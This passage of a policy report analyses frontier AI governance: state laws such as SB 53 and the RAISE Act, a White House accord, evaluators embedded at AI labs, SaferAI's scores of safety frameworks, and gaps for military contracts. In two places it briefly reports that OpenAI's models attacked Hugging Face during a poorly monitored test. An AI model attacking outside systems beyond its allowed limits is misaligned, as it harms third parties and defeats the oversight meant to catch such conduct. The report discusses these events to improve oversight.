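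The company chooses those steps. It could give a board committee a veto or let one executive decide alone, and either would comply as long as the company describes the arrangement and follows it. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Under the EU's rules, the maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. This wording makes it hard to say when a company has broken its framework, because a company that promised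 only to consider a pause can comply without pausing. The law may therefore encourage vague frameworks, since a precise commitment creates a risk of fines.

As of early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have publicly penalised a company under these rules. Press reports of California's November lawsuit against OpenAI mentioned no claim under SB 53.

Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have limited the release decision itself by banning the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments appear to have removed that ban.

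Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028. California has no such requirement, but in October 2026 it passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Validation could help a company or a regulator tell a competent auditor from one who only fills in checklists. The auditor would still need a law or a contract granting access to the company's records.

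Companies disagree about these laws. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* says Anthropic supported SB 53 early on but would prefer a consistent federal approach. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up internal controls to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and assign a committee of independent directors to oversee all three.

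The accord is voluntary, as shown by the quotations in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The text suggests only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir, which both supply the US military, attended the meeting but did not sign.

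The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and has considerable influence over what the auditor examines. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could make the audits more consistent. But Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued the companies for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development.

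Most of the accord was still a plan in early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date, they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance.

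OpenAI already has a committee that could do this job. At Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, directors could learn more about the company's models, and he would find a written report from an auditor awkward to ignore, but the directors could not force him to act on it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone furthest with outside evaluation. In September, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

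Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this might work better than the usual practice of having outsiders test a model's final version shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have prevented it. Outsiders who see only the model also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every use of it or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do this kind of work, but the Hugging Face example supports the argument.

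Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team this access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

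METR will publish its own findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. The company can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged advice and details of how its models are built. METR may then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. If Anthropic hid an embarrassing finding by calling it customer data, METR could object publicly without revealing the finding.

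Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Accenture, a consultancy, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, and Anthropic pays it directly. The two companies also run a joint business group under a December 2025 agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own independence criteria bar evaluators from holding its shares or depending on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but its consultants could still lose business by writing a harsh report.

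Anthropic compares METR's role to that of government supervisors who work permanently inside the largest banks. Unlike those supervisors, whom the banks can't remove, METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The comparison would be closer if a law guaranteed METR's access.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. thezvi praises the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase and may give the assessors more access later. It presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman promised.

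### How outsiders score company governance

In the December 2025 study of twelve safety frameworks, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

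The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% but companies could reach 75% by copying the best parts of one another's frameworks.

| Governance measure | Result across the twelve frameworks |
|---|---|
| Whole governance area | Anthropic 49%, G42 38%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, Google DeepMind 12% |
| An executive risk officer | Eight companies scored 0%; Anthropic was highest with 75% |
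| A risk committee of managers | G42 scored 90%; no other company scored above 25% |
| Internal audit | Seven companies scored 0%; Microsoft was highest with 50% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All twelve companies scored 0% |

The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. This may explain why the framework fits their criteria so well.

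These scores cover only written commitments, which companies don't always keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results that its framework had promised. Conversely, OpenAI's board committee has formally requested two delays, but this would not raise the company's score unless its framework described that power. Anthropic has since given up the right to block METR's findings, an area where it had scored 0%. But its 34% score is for its May 2025 policy, before it dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

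The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do than SaferAI's ratings do. The edition that SaferAI's researchers compared with their own work had 33 indicators in six areas, including safety research and the technical reports released with new models. It rated Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta's framework contained firmer commitments. SaferAI's scores are more useful for judging how much a company has promised and the index for getting a general picture of its safety work, but neither can show what happened in the week before a particular launch.

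### Whether any rule covers a classified contract

The Pentagon agreement of February 2026 is a useful test of these rules because OpenAI committed itself before closing the gap on purchased data. Several of the rules had not yet taken effect, so the table treats each as if it had been in force.

| Instrument | Would it have required a review before the announcement? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No; the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes |
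| California's SB 53 | No, unless OpenAI had promised one in its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; it concerns catastrophic harm from models, not individual contracts |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No; an annual audit would normally come after the announcement |
| White House accord | No; its controls concern how models behave, not who buys them |
| Embedded evaluators | No; they might learn of a contract, but they don't approve it |
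| Outside scores | No; they assess published frameworks, which don't cover contracts |

The EU's exclusion applies whether a public body or a private company runs the system. It doesn't exempt the underlying model from the code if the company also sells that model to the European public. The code requires a company to update its report to the AI Office when a material change in a model's use undermines the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

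But a new customer that wants to analyse purchased phone records would probably not affect the company's conclusions about, say, biological weapons. Even if it did, the company would only have to update the report within a reasonable time after learning of the change. It must finish the update before release only if it has deliberately changed the model and is releasing the changed version in the EU, so the earlier deadline would not apply to a special version on an American military network.

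SB 53 comes closer, because it makes a company follow rules it wrote itself. OpenAI could promise in its framework that an independent lawyer will read any contract involving a red line before the company announces it. If OpenAI then announced such a contract before that review, California could argue that it had broken its framework. The argument might fail, because the law is about catastrophic risk and its definition of that risk doesn't include mass surveillance. Even then, the promise would be public and employees could cite it.

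A state could instead require this review by law. States may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against its contractors, so a law aimed only at Pentagon contracts would invite a constitutional challenge. A rule covering every customer that wants to use a model for surveillance or weapons, including police forces and foreign armies, would be more likely to survive one.

The federal government could regulate these contracts more easily, but it is also the customer. Emil Michael, who negotiated with both OpenAI and Anthropic for the Pentagon, is one of the four officials leading the new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. He may well want reliable systems for the military, but he is unlikely to propose a rule that gives suppliers more time to look for weaknesses in his contracts.

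### Whether compulsory process helps

Companies have been free to set up independent checks for years, but most have not put them in writing, as the scores for internal audit and risk officers indicate. A legal duty would also protect a careful company from its rivals. If the law had required an independent reading of the surveillance clauses, Altman could have told Michael he could not announce anything before Monday. xAI could not have offered to sign on Friday instead, because it would have had to wait too.

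However, a company can satisfy many of these rules without changing any of its decisions. It could meet much of Commitment 8 by naming four people in an organisation chart. In July 2026, OpenAI had a safety framework, an advisory group and a board committee, but its models still attacked Hugging Face during a test that the company was not properly monitoring. Writing more documents might even have distracted the staff who could have noticed the attack.

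The cost of an internal audit, and the delay it causes, depend on what auditors examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of a model with audits of governance, such as who can approve or override a launch. Auditing a model takes scarce specialists and can delay the release, and the findings soon go out of date as people find new ways to attack the model. Auditing governance is cheaper and rarely delays a launch, and the findings stay useful for longer because companies change their decision rights less often than their models. These comparisons are based on reasoning rather than measurement. With major releases about every 110 days, an annual governance audit could check how a company handled roughly three of them without delaying any.

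There is little evidence on whether compulsory review would slow defence work. For a contract like OpenAI's, a few days of legal review would be short compared with the months of security testing that ChatGPT needed even for unclassified use. A real emergency could justify a written waiver, but the waiver would need to go to the board, because companies might otherwise treat every contract as an emergency.

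Small companies have a stronger objection, because a firm with 30 employees can't easily find an executive to monitor risk who has no part in research or products. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this through exemptions. The code lets a smaller company give oversight to a single director. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety rules expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold for computing power, 10^25 operations, could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission changed it.

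Exemptions based on size make less sense for sensitive contracts. A small company can sell a police force a tool for tracking protesters that runs on a fairly ordinary model. California's lawmakers recognised a similar problem in SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), where they accepted that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A rule for sensitive contracts would therefore have to depend on the use, regardless of the size of the supplier or its model. A small supplier's main cost might be a few days of an outside lawyer's time per sensitive contract, much less than a standing audit department would cost.
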